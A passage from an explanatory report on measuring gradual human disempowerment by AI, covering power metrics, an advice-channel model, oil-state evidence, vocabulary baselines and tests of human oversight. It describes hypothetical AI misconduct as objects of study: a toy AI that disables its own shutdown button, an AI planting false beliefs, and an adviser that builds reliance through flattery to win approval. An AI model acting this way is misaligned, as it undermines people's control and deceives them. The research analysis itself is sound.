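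Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the gap between the two can be arbitrarily large. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and an AI decides what she can control. Under the first arrangement, the AI blocks all four goals but gives her seven switches unrelated to them. At each step she can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Under the second, she can reach whichever goal she likes. This allows only 13 histories (four goals, each reached at one of three steps, or no goal at all), or about 3.7 bits. An AI built to maximise her empowerment would give her the switches, and adding more switches widens the gap without limit. Similarly, someone with thousands of settings on her phone and no say over her rent could get a very high empowerment score.

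Measuring how much a person's goal affects what happens would fix only part of the problem. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define goal revelation as the mutual information between the goal and the whole course of events, so it is high if an observer could work out what she wanted from what happened. The useless switches score zero, but swapping the labels does not change the score. In their example, a person with two possible goals gets the one she is pursuing 90% of the time, and goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the outcomes so that pursuing either goal leads to the other, she never gets what she wants, but goal revelation is still 0.9 bits because an observer who knew about the swap could still infer her goal from the result.

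The proof assumes that the person keeps behaving the same way after the swap. In a lift, she would notice the problem within a few rides and press the other button. If a country's tax reforms did the opposite of what voters intended, voters might take decades to find out, and by then the connection between votes and results could have changed again.

### Counting the goals people could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals instead of actions. Sen's work on capabilities inspired their approach. For every goal on a list, they calculate the probability C that a person would reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. They then combine these probabilities into the person's individual power:

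I = log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all goals)

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, with a suggested value of 2, which gives extra weight to goals a person can reach reliably. Someone who can choose among k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. The formula is derived from axioms. For instance, adding an unreachable goal to the list should change nothing, and a person's power over two unrelated matters should equal the sum of their power over each.

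The table compares this measure with empowerment for the lift example, ignoring delay. Heitzig and Potham require the list to include a goal already met in the current state, so being on the ground floor counts as a fifth goal.

| Buttons | Empowerment | Individual power (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 2 bits | 2.32 bits |
| No labels, so she guesses | 2 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Every label wrong, and she trusts them | 2 bits | 0 bits |

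Individual power distinguishes the three cases because it includes a model of how the person behaves. It therefore requires more information and depends on that model being right. If we wrongly assumed that the woman knew the unlabelled buttons by heart, her score would be 2.32 bits.

In a less contrived test, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 simple situations in which every outcome was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches or wrong labels. The situations ranked fairly similarly by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with individual power, with an average rank correlation of 0.58. That correlation is too weak for one measure to replace the other, even though the conditions favoured agreement.

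The value of ζ expresses a judgement about what power is, and no observation could show which value is correct. Heitzig and Potham calculate the best number of options to give someone who sometimes picks the wrong one by mistake. A longer menu of options allows more goals but makes mistakes more likely. With ζ = 2, their formula gives the highest score to a menu from which people pick what they wanted only slightly more than half the time. For people to succeed nine times in ten with the highest-scoring menu, ζ would have to be about 10.

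They face a similar choice when they combine the power of different people. Their combined score gives very little weight to additional power for those who already have a lot, and a parameter ξ (xi) controls how strongly it protects those with the least. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1, while one person with 1 bit and another with 6 have a combined score of about 0.96. With ξ = 3, no increase in the power of seven people who have 1 bit each can make up for taking an eighth person's only bit. This is at least an explicit way to combine people's interests, and others can reject it or recalculate the score with a different ξ.

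The total also falls by one bit if the population doubles and nobody's power changes. This need not matter when the total is used for its original purpose of guiding an AI system's decisions, but it would distort comparisons between countries, or between a country now and fifty years ago, unless researchers corrected for it. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties with population ethics and with deciding who counts as human in very large settings.

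The measure gives people full credit for what they can do only with AI's help, which is a bigger problem for detecting gradual disempowerment. In one of Heitzig and Potham's toy models, an AI that tries to increase human power will often let people pause it, but will usually disable the button that destroys it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. Heitzig and Potham also expect that such an AI might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped people reach their goals. People who depended on AI for everything could have a very high score, as long as the AI kept helping. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the calculation could include a small probability that the AI will start to act at random or even against human power. That would lower the scores of people who depend on AI, but somebody would have to choose the probability.

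### An adviser that can only talk

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models how an AI that only gives advice could gain power even though people are free to ignore it. In one example, a woman asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them. A year later she follows them turn by turn and could not reconstruct the route herself. Her goals have not changed, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

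Oberman represents this reliance by ε (epsilon), the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. If ε is 0.3, she does as the AI advises three times in ten, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance changes from one round to the next:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

The first term makes reliance fade at a rate δ (delta). The second makes it grow by an amount that depends on η (eta), which is how strongly a message encourages reliance. Flattering messages, for example, have a high η. If η is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, someone who starts with no reliance will follow the advice 14% of the time after 15 messages and half the time after 69.

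Oberman requires a measure of power to meet four conditions. It must not depend on a probability distribution over what people might want, because critics of earlier theorems about power argue that the results depend heavily on such distributions. It must measure the ability to change outcomes, not how good the available outcomes are. It must be calibrated so that the AI's power is zero when its messages have no effect, and equals that of an agent acting directly when the person always complies. Finally, it must allow subtraction, so that a single number can express how much power the person has lost. Oberman says empowerment fails this last condition.

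Oberman's own measure of human power is the value a person can guarantee herself. She chooses the best plan she can without using the AI's messages, the AI then sends the messages that are worst for her, and her power is the value she still gets. In his smallest example, each round offers a hard task that she values at 1 and an easy one that she values at 0. On her own, she always does the hard task. An adviser that recommends the easy one can divert her in a fraction ε of rounds, so she can guarantee 1 − ε per round. Oberman relates this to the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, which holds that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does.

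The loss index is separate from this guarantee. It compares what she could have attained at the start, without AI, to what she can expect later, given how the AI actually behaves. Suppose ε has risen to 0.8, but the adviser always recommends the hard task and she always does it. The index then shows no loss, even though she can now guarantee only 0.2 per round. Kulveit and colleagues would worry about the 0.2, because the adviser could change its recommendation tomorrow. Davidson might reply that she is still getting everything she wanted. Both numbers are needed because the index alone would not show the fall in her influence.

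Oberman also calculates when an adviser would deliberately build reliance. He assumes that the user gives the adviser approval in each round, and gives more when they rely on it more. A message that builds reliance lowers approval slightly at first but raises it later. With his illustrative numbers, the adviser's best strategy includes such messages in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15. If the session had no limit and reliance did not fade, the adviser would stop after 64 such messages, when the user followed about 47% of its advice. A test on the first day would show no reliance in any of these cases.

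The baseline for the loss index is fixed at the human's initial abilities and wants, so it does not fall if people come to expect less. However, the model assumes that she could always do the task alone as well as she did at the start. Oberman acknowledges that unassisted skills decay with disuse, which would be a further loss that the index leaves out. He also does not model changing wants, which he leaves for future work. If she really learned that she prefers the easy task, like the woman who moved to the city and liked it, an index tied to her original wants would count this as a loss.

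This baseline is even harder to apply to a whole society. A child who has used AI since she learned to read has no initial, unassisted self. Using her parents as the baseline would require assuming that she should want what they wanted.

### Who supplies the model, the goals and the baseline

Heitzig and Potham assume a finite world in which the AI knows the probability of every result of every action. One can write such a model for a lift, and perhaps for a benefits office, but nobody has one for a national economy. They warn that flaws in building the model could lead to "wishful thinking", in which its picture of the world or of people's goals is convenient but wrong. They also hope to derive the list of human goals from what large language models have learned. This might work for guiding a robot, but it would be a poor way to judge an AI-shaped society, because the AI would supply part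 of the standard.

The list of goals can determine the result. Suppose the residents of a town can each get any of 100 consumer goods and any of 8 changes to how the town is run, all with certainty. Their individual power is log₂ 108, or about 6.8 bits. AI then increases the number of goods to 1,000 and takes over running the town, so residents can no longer get any of the 8 changes. Their power rises to about 10 bits. Under one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, the formula can't depend on which goals are which, so a say in local government can't count for more than another consumer good. An analyst could get the opposite result by splitting "a say in local government" into thousands of separate goals.

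Letting the public choose the list of goals would be better than leaving the choice to an AI company. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective decisions arise throughout the development of AI systems, and that social choice theory provides criteria for judging how people make them. Choosing the goals could be one of these decisions. But society would already have shaped what the voters want, and somebody would have to propose the options. Oberman raises a related problem for his proposed cap on an adviser's influence, which works only if the interaction cannot loosen it. The people in the institutions that enforce the cap use AI themselves, and he says his guarantee covers a single relationship, not a whole system.

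The goal-based measures seem more useful for particular services whose records show what people wanted and what they got. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a minimum for goal revelation that researchers could calculate from such records. It compares how often people achieve their goal with how often the outcome would satisfy a goal picked at random from the list of possible goals. Suppose people come to a benefits office's AI assistant for one of four things, and each session achieves exactly one of them. If 90% of people get what they came for, compared with 25% by chance, goal revelation is at least 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. If the outcome had nothing to do with what people came for, the minimum would be zero.

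The number of bits can mislead on its own. If every claimant got one of the three things she had not come for, the minimum would still be about 0.4 bits, because each outcome would reveal one thing she didn't want. A report therefore has to give the plain success rate as well. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn against using the measure to train the system, because that would expose the measure to Goodhart's law. The measure depends on an accurate record of what each person came for. If the form has only four boxes, a claimant who came to object to the rules themselves will either tick the wrong one or be missing from the data.

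## Comparisons with other countries and earlier periods

The formal measures require somebody to model what would happen if people had different abilities or made different choices. Some of these alternatives have already happened. Some governments have needed their people less than others have, every society has a past without AI, and some places will adopt AI later than others. These comparisons cannot show that a society is well aligned, because they only compare it with another human society. They may show that one society serves its people worse than the other, but only if the two would otherwise have developed in much the same way.

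### States that live on oil

Rentier states are the closest existing parallel to a state that no longer needs its citizens. The economist Hazem Beblawi defined them as states that receive income directly from foreigners, with only a few people producing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses them to illustrate how governments might behave if they relied on taxes from AI. People who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say, and a government with its own income can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

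Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether oil income makes countries less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each state from 0 to 10 for democracy and predicted that score from the state's oil exports as a share of GDP, its income per person and its democracy score, all measured five years earlier. He also allowed for the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and events that affected every country in a given year.

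He estimates that oil wealth alone lowers a state's democracy score by about 1.5 points if the state relies on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995. The effect is larger in poor countries. If a country of 20 million people with an income of $800 per person found a field producing $10 billion of oil a year, its score would be 0.93 points lower after five years. At an income of $8,000 per person, the drop would be only 0.16. Other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not reduce democracy. This fits the theory, since farming employs far more people and most of the money goes to private sellers rather than the state.

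The evidence that taxation explains oil's effect on democracy is weaker. States that raised more of their revenue from personal and company taxes were more democratic, but allowing for this reduced oil's estimated effect by only 17%. The link with taxes also disappeared when Ross measured them two or three years earlier instead of one. He found signs that oil states were also less democratic because they spent more on patronage and on their armies. An AI-funded government could also do both, but these results give little support to the idea that a state stays responsive mainly because it needs taxes.

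### The dispute over the long run

Saudi Arabia and Sweden differ in many ways besides oil. Researchers can address this with country fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself at other times, so that lasting features such as geography or colonial history cannot produce the result. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

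Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pursued this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They assembled data from 1800 to 2006 and found no systematic tendency for oil or mineral wealth to make countries less democratic. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries one at a time. In 8, more resource wealth went with less democracy, as the theory predicts. In 19 it went with more democracy, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

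Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data. They point out that countries produced hardly any oil for most of those two centuries. Before 1918, no country produced $100 of oil per person a year (in 2007 dollars), and in 1949 only four did. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced better contracts on them. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

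They also object that Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country analysis had no control group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries changed much faster, so the oil states' gains are not good evidence against a curse. The table shows a country's chance of becoming democratic in a given year.

| | Little or no oil | Oil income above $100 per person |
|---|---|---|
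| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, an undemocratic country without oil would have a 56% chance of becoming democratic within 22 years, compared with 29% for one with oil.

This comparison does not remove lasting differences between the two groups, but Andersen and Ross also find a negative effect after 1980 when they use country fixed effects. Its size depends heavily on when they assume the relationship changed. If oil income per person rises by one standard deviation, about $2,600 a year, the democracy score falls over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. A pattern is easier to find if one can choose the date after seeing the data. Andersen and Ross have an independent reason to expect a change around then, but seizures of oil assets peaked between 1973 and 1976, several years before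 the strongest effects. They suggest that governments with new oil money could resist the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s, but admit they cannot prove it.

Later work mostly supports the narrower claim. The political scientist Ranjit Lall reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, using a method that fills gaps with several plausible values, and also found a negative relationship only after the nationalisations. Ross (2013) reviews the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and describes the evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer as robust. Smith and Waldner consider whether the curse holds only at certain times and in certain places in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. They note that the United States and Canada grew rich partly from natural resources and stayed democratic, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

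The best-supported conclusion is that, since about 1980, authoritarian governments with oil have been less likely to give way to democracy. But Kulveit and colleagues worry about people losing influence they already have, and Andersen and Ross cite studies in which oil had no average effect on countries that were already democratic. Even among oil producers after 1984, oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores. A democracy score is also a poor measure of alignment, because an oil state that gave its citizens excellent hospitals but no vote would score near zero.

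Rentier states may be more useful for checking indicators than for predicting what AI will do. For example, a measure of citizens' influence should score an oil-funded autocracy lower than a tax-funded democracy of similar wealth, even if both provide good public services.

### How AI income would differ from oil

A government can seize oil wells on its territory, but it would find it much harder to seize the profits of an AI company whose staff, chips and bank accounts are abroad. This difference matters if Andersen and Ross are right that oil strengthened autocrats only once the state controlled the income. A country that buys its AI from foreign companies may then have more in common with an oil producer of 1955 than with one of 1985. But oil had not replaced the 1955 producer's workers, so the state could still tax them, whereas AI might take the jobs of the people who pay most of the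 tax.

Oil can only pay for soldiers and officials, while AI might also do some of their work, in which case studies of oil would understate the danger. The studies might overstate it for established democracies, where courts, parties and the press are in place before the money arrives. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out, so it would be a mistake to apply Ross's estimate of 1.5 points for Kuwait to a country that gets the same share of its income from AI.

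Researchers studying oil states could also compare them with a hundred or so countries that had little oil. If most countries come to depend on AI at about the same time, nobody will be able to make the kind of comparison Andersen and Ross used to show that the oil states had fallen behind.

Some groups in history also became less necessary to others. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting with most of the wealth. This counts against the hope that people will keep their influence over an AI economy simply by owning shares. The paper also cites Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors had, but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. A count of artworks alone would suggest that these cultures were thriving.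 In both cases, though, other people gained the influence, and the groups that lost it still mattered to human society in general.

### Records from before AI

Old records are a fixed baseline in one sense, because AI cannot have influenced a text from 2010. Duvenaud's plan to train models on text from before 1930 is attractive for the same reason. The best-developed use of such a baseline is to estimate how much of scientific writing AI has changed.

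*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), by Dmitry Kobak and colleagues, measures changes in word use with the same reasoning used to estimate excess deaths in an epidemic. It covers 14.4 million English abstracts from the medical database PubMed. For each word, Kobak and colleagues calculated the share of abstracts that contained it in 2021 and 2022, extended the trend in a straight line to 2024, and subtracted this forecast from the actual 2024 share. For the word "potential", the excess was 4.5 percentage points.

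Events can also spread new words. During the Covid pandemic, almost all the excess words concerned the subject of the research, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", whereas in 2024 almost all were matters of style. A new disease would not explain why scientists in every field suddenly preferred the same adjectives, and ChatGPT had appeared at the end of November 2022.

If AI is the only cause of the excess, at least 4.5% of abstracts must have passed through a language model, since each abstract counts only once however often it uses the word. Kobak and colleagues get a higher figure by counting abstracts that contain any of a set of marker words. Their headline estimate for 2024 is at least 13.5%. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) explains that this is the average of the results from two such sets. One set contains ten hand-picked words, and the other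 all the rarer style words with an excess.

The same group has since published an update, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), which uses a five-year trend from 2018 to 2022 and a slightly better calculation. Let q be the share of all abstracts that contain a word, h the share among those written by people alone, m the share among those an AI has worked on, and β the share that an AI has worked on. Then

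q = (1 − β)h + βm

and therefore β = (q − h)/(m − h). Nobody can observe m directly, but it can't be more than 1, so β is at least (q − h)/(1 − h). In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, and the earlier trend predicted 33%. This gives 0.17/0.67, or at least 25% of abstracts. The true share could be much higher. If 80% of the abstracts that AI had worked on contained "these", it would be 0.17/0.47, or about 36%.

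The method depends on the trend in human writing continuing as before. The Korean study tests this on abstracts from 2022, nearly all written before ChatGPT existed, so any excess there is a false alarm. This test cannot rule out later changes with other causes, such as new instructions from journals. People may also pick up the style of AI from reading it. A scientist who has never used a chatbot but has read a thousand abstracts polished by one may start to write "these" more often. The method would then wrongly count her abstract as AI-assisted, although AI had influenced her writing.

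Excess vocabulary can therefore show roughly when AI arrived in a body of text and give a minimum for how far it has spread, but it doesn't measure alignment. A Korean doctor with an important finding and weak English might use AI to say what she means and reach readers who would otherwise have ignored her. Her colleague might let AI decide what his results mean and sign whatever it writes. If both abstracts contain the same marker words, they contribute equally to the excess, even though AI has increased her influence over medicine and reduced his.

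A baseline for alignment would have to record what people wanted and what they got. For example, a benefits office might have kept ten thousand letters that claimants sent in 2015, along with its decisions and the results of any appeals. Researchers could rate those files and recent ones by the same criteria, in random order and with the dates removed, to avoid judging old cases by one standard and new ones by another. They would still judge both by today's standards, and claimants in 2015 might have wanted different things than claimants do now.

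Fixed records also become less useful with time. A five-year trend can plausibly predict the use of "these" three years later, but probably not thirty years later, because ordinary English will have changed by then for many reasons.

### Early and late adopters

AI reaches some regions, firms and offices later than others, so researchers can use the late ones as a temporary control group. Suppose a town council starts using AI to screen residents' proposals, and the share of proposals it carries out falls from 40% to 30%. In a similar council still without AI, the share falls from 40% to 37%. If both shares would have fallen by the same amount without AI, then AI accounts for 7 of the 10 points. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison because it subtracts one change from another.

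Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond used a staggered comparison of this kind in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). A software company gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies, with different agents getting it at different times. In data on 5,172 agents, the researchers found that access to the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most. The best agents worked slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

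The design gives good evidence that the assistant caused the increase, because the agents worked for the same company and dealt with similar customers. But issues resolved per hour measures the agents' output and gives little information about their influence. The researchers suggest that the assistant passed on the best agents' methods to newer ones. If so, the company may have needed its best agents less, which would weaken their position when they asked for a raise. A study of the agents' influence would have to track things such as pay negotiations and how often managers acted on their complaints.

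Comparisons become less reliable when adopters and non-adopters compete. For example, two firms might each start with 100 workers. One adopts AI, cuts its prices, wins customers from the other and ends up with 95 workers, while the other shrinks to 80. Compared with its rival, the adopter seems to have saved 15 jobs, although the two firms together have lost 25. In other cases, the comparison understates AI's effect because it misses any loss of influence that early and late adopters share.

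As AI adoption spreads, researchers also run out of places that have not adopted it. They may then compare new adopters with earlier ones, which distorts the results if the effects of AI grow over time. Suppose a county adopts AI and its residents' influence falls by 2 points in the first year and by another 3 in the second. A neighbouring county adopts AI in that second year and loses 2 points. An analyst who treated the first county as unaffected by AI that year would see that the second county lost one point less, and would wrongly conclude that adopting AI had raised its residents' influence by a point.

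Public offices are probably the best place to use this method, because two tax offices in different counties do not compete for customers. A government that planned to introduce AI anyway could draw lots to decide which offices went first, then compare the offices on how often people got what they came for and how often they successfully challenged a decision. This would work for perhaps a few years, and even then it would miss anything that affected all the offices together, such as a legislature rewriting the tax code to suit the software.

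### What to record before adoption is complete

Some baseline data will be impossible to collect later. The most basic is a register of when each court, ministry, school or large firm began to use AI, for which decisions, and whether the AI only gave advice or could act on its own. Without the dates, researchers can't tell early adopters from late ones.

Researchers also need full records of decisions that people made without AI, including what each applicant asked for, what the office decided and why, and whether anyone reversed the decision. Summary statistics will not be enough, because if researchers in 2040 think of a better measure of influence, they can apply it to ten thousand complete case files from 2026 but not to a report that 62% of claims succeeded. Where privacy rules require offices to destroy old files, an archive could keep a random sample under restricted access.

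Testing the theory behind gradual disempowerment would require governments to record how much they depend on people. The tax measure that Ross used would not show this, because it combines taxes on people's incomes with taxes on company profits. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could get the same score as one funded by taxes on wages. Statisticians would have to publish the two kinds of tax separately, along with the number of people a state needs for its administration and policing. Surveys that match public opinion to later policy, like those of Gilens and Page, should also continue in places where officials do not yet use AI much, so that researchers can compare any later gap between opinion and policy with an earlier one.

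For culture, an archive would need dated texts, songs and films, with figures on how many people read, heard or watched them. It should also include new work by people who have agreed not to use AI, which would help researchers distinguish people who use AI from those who imitate its style.

A single year of any of these data would not establish a trend, and two years make a poor forecast. If researchers draw a line through the figures for 2021 and 2022 and extend it to 2024, an error of one point in the 2022 figure shifts the forecast by three points. If they fit the line to the figures for 2018 to 2022, the same error shifts the forecast by one point. Errors in the frequency of common words across millions of abstracts are too small to matter much, but a survey of a thousand people can easily be off by two or three points in any year. Offices that expect to adopt AI in 2030 would therefore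 have to start keeping records now.

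## Tests that remove the AI or plant errors

Researchers can create their own comparisons to test whether human judgment changes the result. An organisation can plant wrong decisions and see whether the people in charge stop them, or switch its AI off for a while and see how well people do the work alone. These tests also provide a known correct answer, which most measures of influence lack. If a tester edits an AI's recommendation so that it refuses a valid claim, we know, without having to trust the official or the AI, that the official should reject the recommendation.

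### An official with a veto

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests planting errors to find out whether people are "rubber-stamping" an AI's decisions. The tester sends them examples they should flag and counts how many they miss.

Suppose an AI in a benefits office recommends granting or refusing each claim, and an official can veto any recommendation, so she formally controls every decision. Over several months, a tester adds 100 recommendations with clear errors, such as refusing a claimant because of somebody else's income, and she vetoes 15 of them. If she treats real errors the same way, about 85% of the AI's wrong recommendations take effect even though she could veto them. With only 100 trials, the true share of errors she vetoes could plausibly be from 9% to 23%, but even at 23% she would have very little control.

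The tester also has to know how often the official vetoes correct recommendations. If she vetoes 15% of those too, she is doing no better than picking files at random. If she vetoes only 1% of them, she is noticing some errors, though she misses most. It also matters which errors she catches. If the 15 she stopped would each have left a family with no income, and the 85 she missed would each have cost somebody a few dollars, then her vetoes prevented much more than 15% of the harm.

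Planted decisions must not reach real claimants, so the software has to hold them back after the official has signed them.

### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports have used planted errors for more than two decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration would add a system called threat image projection to its new baggage scanners, to keep security staff alert and record their responses. The most thorough evaluation is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They explain that such systems typically insert X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of 1–4% of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it; otherwise,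 staff inspect the bag further.

Buser and colleagues had four years of data from a European airport, covering 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. They first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck, and psychologists usually want at least 0.7. About 100 images per screener were enough to reach that level, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them on average.

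A score that could affect somebody's job should have a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9. If a test with reliability r becomes k times as long, its reliability rises to

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.7 and k = 4, the formula gives 0.90, so each screener would have to see about 400 images. A benefits official who received 20 planted errors a month would need 20 months to receive 400. But a tester who only wants to know whether the veto works in the office as a whole can combine all the officials' results.

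Buser and colleagues also checked whether screeners who are better at spotting fictional bombs are also better at spotting real threats. The airport regularly sent people through security with real prohibited items, and nearly 1,200 of these covert tests involved screeners in the dataset. Those who did better on the planted images were more likely to catch the real items. Performance on the covert tests is the kind of outside criterion that Cronbach and Meehl describe. Earlier evidence was mixed. A 2017 study that Buser and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

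Planted errors can be too easy to spot if they look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger showed 600 of an airport's planted X-ray images to 83 screeners (*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, 2025). About one image in six looked artificial, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Screeners found these misaligned items more easily, but the effect was small. Without the misaligned items, screeners at the airport would have missed an estimated 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%. Officials might similarly learn to recognise planted files by quirks in how the tester writes them.

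The test also changes how people perform. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, so planting threats improves screeners' detection as well as measuring it. If a benefits office planted errors only in January, the result would probably overstate how many errors its officials caught during the rest of the year.

An AI recommendation can serve as a planted error only if it is clearly wrong, such as a mistake of fact or an obvious breach of the rules, just as nearly everybody agrees that a bomb should not get onto a plane. If an AI recommends closing a village school to save money, the tester can't treat this as an error without putting her own opinion in place of the missing standard.

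### Errors that nobody plants or acts on

A researcher on human oversight, commenting on the forum post, agrees that planting errors is a good idea but says it will mostly catch failures that people already expect. It also misses institutional reasons for not acting, such as fear of liability or a slow response to correctly identified errors.

For example, of 100 planted errors, officials might notice 60, report 30 and get 15 of the decisions changed. Some might say nothing because reporting an error would mean admitting that the office has made the same mistake for years. Others might report it to a manager who does nothing for months. If the tester only measured whether officials could recognise errors, the office would score 60%, although its staff got only 15% of the wrong decisions changed. To measure the second figure, the tester would have to follow each planted error until somebody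 reversed the decision or the deadline passed. Managers would have to be kept from knowing which cases were planted, so an outside auditor would probably have to run the test.

This does not help with errors the auditor hasn't thought of. She can test for some omissions. In the earlier clinic example, she could remove the best site from the AI's shortlist and see whether any committee member asked about it, but only if she knew about the site herself.

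### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Planting errors tests whether people correct an AI while it is running, and removing the AI tests whether they could do the work without it. These abilities are related, because an official who can no longer assess a claim herself will probably struggle to recognise a bad assessment.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The system then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before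 it arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, so that the doctors could get used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

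The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when deciding without it. They cite an experiment on breast X-rays in which physicians detected less when they expected AI support, and another in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI.

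The table also shows that AI's apparent benefit depends on the baseline. If we compare only the last two rows, AI seems to raise detection by about 3 points. But the doctors found more before they had AI than they later found with it, though that difference is not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that other trials have overstated the benefits of AI because their control groups were doctors whose performance had already declined. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each of those trials had previously used AI.

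The study did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the centres introduced AI, so something else may explain the decline. The most worrying possibility is that doctors were busier and looked less carefully. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 after. The researchers had no data on how long each inspection took, which Zhou considers an important gap. The two centres with the largest declines also had unusually high detection rates at the start, so some of the fall could be a return to normal. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

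### Later studies of the same question

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The measure this time was how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rates in the three periods were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, which shows no sign of lost skill. But with just over 1,000 examinations in each period, the study could have missed a real decline of 4 or 5 percentage points.

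The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell back to 36.3% after it was removed. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change between the first period and the last. Three of these doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, so their results are especially uncertain.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland might be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If doctors' attention recovers once they know they won't have help, the problem would be habit more than lost ability, and much easier to reverse. But in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) report that doctors at a Japanese centre also alternated between AI and no AI, and their performance without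 it did not decline over three years. Doctors can improve a lot in three years for other reasons, so their growing experience could have concealed a decline caused by AI.

Henry and East (2026) use the Japanese data to raise a different problem in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and only 16 in the equally large group with it, and Henry and East suspect that AI draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The adenoma detection rate became a standard measure of quality because patients of doctors with high rates later get cancer less often. Henry and East think this is probably because a high rate reflects careful inspection. If AI raises the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas, the rate may no longer be a good measure of how careful the doctor was or how well she protects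 her patients. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team answers that unmeasured differences between the patients are a likelier explanation for the gap in cancers, because the numbers are small and AI mainly helps with small, subtle growths.

So far, this research shows that a decline in skill is possible, but not that it is general. A randomised crossover trial, which Budzyń and colleagues call for, would give much better evidence. Some doctors would work with AI first and then without it, and others would do the reverse, so researchers could separate the effect of AI from that of the season or workload. Even if the trial found a loss of skill, that would not by itself show a loss of influence. A hospital whose doctors depend on AI may still choose its equipment and policies, but it would find it harder to refuse if the supplier doubled its price.

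### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

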